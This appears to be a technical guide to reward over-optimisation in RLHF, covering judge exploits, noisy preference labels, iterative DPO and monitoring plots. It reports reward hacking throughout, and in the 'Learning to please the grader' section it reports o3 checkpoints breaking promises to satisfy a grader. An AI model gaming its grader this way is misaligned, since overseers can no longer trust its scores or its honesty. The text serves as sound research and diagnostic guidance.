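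They then built 15,000 pairs from the counselling run, each matching a preferred reply that had none of the known bad habits with a reply that had at least one, and refitted the judge on these and its original 30,000 comparisons. In the next run the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the policy's exploits were new. Since the preferred replies also had to score well with the old judge, the new pairs could not correct errors that nobody had yet noticed. The judge's accuracy on its test set was 78.5% before refitting and 78.6% after, so test accuracy did not reveal the exploits. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that equally accurate reward models can produce policies of different quality.

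Watching for exploits during training did help. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses and their scores, and described any bad habit that the judge seemed to reward. A second model then deducted half a point from a response for each of these habits it showed. With these penalties, the final scores were 3.80 and 60.5. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured this method, but two other graders gave the same ranking.

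*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on only the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. The policy reached a higher final reward than with standard PPO. Reweighting can make the reward model more accurate on responses that were rare in the data, but it can't replace comparisons that were never collected.

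Refitting the judge can even make its errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy determines the data used to train the next judge. If the judge is too small to represent true quality, a batch full of exploits can reinforce the mistake behind them. Their remedy adjusts each response's score by how much that score changed when the judge was last updated. A fall in the score suggests that the judge had overrated the response. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the adjusted method won 242 comparisons with ordinary iterative training, lost 201 and tied 374. The advantage is small, but developers can also use score changes as a simple diagnostic, by scoring one set of responses with the old and new judges and reading those whose scores fell most.

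### When the labels are wrong

Over-optimisation can happen even when every label is correct, but wrong labels make it happen sooner, and repeated training against a fixed judge can greatly amplify their effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the labels in the experiment that compared DP3O with iterative DPO. They fitted the judge once, to the flipped labels, and used it for all three rounds. The table gives win rates averaged over the same two opponents as before. RDPO is a version of DPO that allows for a constant rate of wrong labels.

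| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| RDPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat DPO, but its lead shrank from 9.4 points to 5.3. With 45% flipped, each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse. By the third round, it won 17% of comparisons with the supervised model it had started from, while the DPO policy won 52%.

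Raising the share of flipped labels from 30% to 45% weakens the preference signal more than the 15-point increase suggests. If 73% of raters prefer response A, randomly flipping 30% of all labels leaves 59% in favour of A, and flipping 45% leaves 52%. The majority's lead over an even split falls from 23 points to 9 with 30% flipped, and to 2 with 45% flipped. Measuring that lead with the original relative precision would take about 6 times as many labels at 30% and 100 times as many at 45%.

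DPO trains directly on the wrong labels, but because the flips are random, their effects largely cancel and leave a weak push in the right direction. A judge fitted to those labels can learn an accidental pattern and apply it to every new pair. Zhang and colleagues blame the hard labels that iterative DPO takes from an inaccurate judge, which discard the judge's uncertainty. A judge that labelled pairs at random would probably have left the policy near a 50% win rate against its starting model. The drop to 17% suggests that this judge consistently ranked worse responses higher.

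Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses then spreads the error. Suppose the judge gives its highest scores to a worthless stock phrase, and the policy uses the phrase in 10% of its responses. With eight responses per prompt, 57% of prompts have at least one response containing the phrase, and such a response becomes the preferred one. If training raises the policy's use of the phrase to 30%, this happens for 94% of prompts in the next round. Nothing corrects the error, because the judge never changes and the human comparisons are no longer in the training data. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds that such errors can accumulate when each round's policy becomes the next reference model.

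A noise level of 30% may be realistic. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of the labels in commonly used preference datasets are wrong. Developers can check their own data by having a second rater label a few hundred pairs. If each rater independently chose the wrong response 30% of the time, two raters would agree on 58% of pairs. OpenAI's labellers agreed on about 73%. Even if all their disagreements were mistakes rather than differences in taste, that would correspond to an error rate of 16%.

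The right remedy depends on that measurement. RDPO scored 6 points higher than DPO when 30% of labels were flipped but 5 points lower when the labels were clean, so correcting for noise that isn't there can do harm. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Removing pairs that several judges flagged as unreliable worked better than relying on one judge or flipping the suspect labels. Reading a sample of the flagged pairs before removing them is still worthwhile, because raters may have noticed something that all the judges missed.

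### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to favour what its grader (the process that scores its responses) rewards over what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

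A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader grew during training on some coding and alignment tasks, though unevenly.

The study does not compare online with offline training, so it gives no evidence that DPO on stored pairs would avoid the problem. It does show that ordinary tests can miss the problem, because wherever the grader and the raters agree, a model that follows the grader gives the same responses as one that does what the raters want. Tests should therefore include prompts where the grader's known preferences conflict with the raters', such as a request for a short answer when the grader favours long ones.

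### What to hold out and what to plot

Before training, a developer should set aside four things:

1. A thousand prompts that neither the policy nor the judge trains on. Half serve for choosing checkpoints and half for the final comparison, because the best of many checkpoints usually looks better than it is on the prompts that selected it.
2. Several hundred of the existing human comparisons, to test the judge on familiar responses.
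3. An independent evaluator, preferably a model from a different family, that never labels training data.
4. Money for about 300 new human comparisons per round, each labelled by two raters.

After each round, the latest policy, the previous one and the starting model all answer the 500 prompts used to choose checkpoints. The developer plots the judge's average score, the latest policy's win rates against the other two according to the independent evaluator, KL divergence from the original reference model, average length, and diversity. A simple sign of low diversity is a large share of responses with the same opening words or the same five-word phrase. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so a 45% win rate against the previous policy is a warning, while 49% could easily be chance.

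Training loss is a poor substitute for these plots. In *EvalStop* (2026), a rule that stopped runs when the loss levelled off caught only 38% of over-optimising runs and stopped 25% of healthy ones. A rule based on evaluation results stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising.

| Pattern | Likely fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score and independent win rate both rise | None visible | Continue |
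| Judge score rises, win rate falls, KL divergence grows | Over-optimisation | Return to the best checkpoint |
| Judge score and length rise, win rate at equal length is flat | The judge rewards length | Penalise length or correct the judge |
| Judge score rises, diversity falls | A repeated exploit, or a collapse in entropy | Read samples and penalise the habit |
| Win rate is below 50% against the starting model from the first round | Bad labels or a bad judge | Measure agreement between raters |
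| Nothing moves | The penalty is too strong, or the judge can't separate the responses | Lower β, then check the judge |

### Whether to stop, refit or buy labels

The 300 human comparisons resolve what the plots leave unclear. Each pair should contain one response from the latest policy and one from the best earlier checkpoint, because two responses from the latest policy may share the same exploit. For example, if both begin with "Okay", the judge can overrate both while ranking them correctly.

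Suppose the judge predicts that the latest policy will win 85% of these comparisons, but raters prefer it in only 48%. The standard error is about 3 points, so the judge is clearly wrong about what training has changed. The developer should stop the run and return to the earlier checkpoint, even if the judge is accurate on the old comparisons. If the judge predicts 55% and raters choose the latest policy in 51%, the judge is roughly right and the policy has little left to gain from it. Stopping then makes sense unless the developer has better prompts or a stronger starting model.

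After a failure like the first, the next step depends on how often the raters agree with each other. If they agree on barely more than half of the pairs, clearer instructions should come before new labels, which would otherwise be as noisy as the old ones. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge needs correcting. A penalty may be enough if the judge's errors follow one visible pattern. Reweighting the old comparisons is worth trying if the stored data contain responses like the new ones.

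Otherwise the developer needs new human labels, probably several thousand, on the latest policy's responses. The judge should be trained on the old and new labels together, and the policy should start again from the supervised model. Refitting the judge has worked if the next run gets further from the reference model before its independent win rate starts to fall. If the win rate starts to fall at the same point and raters still agree with one another, a larger judge is the next thing to try.
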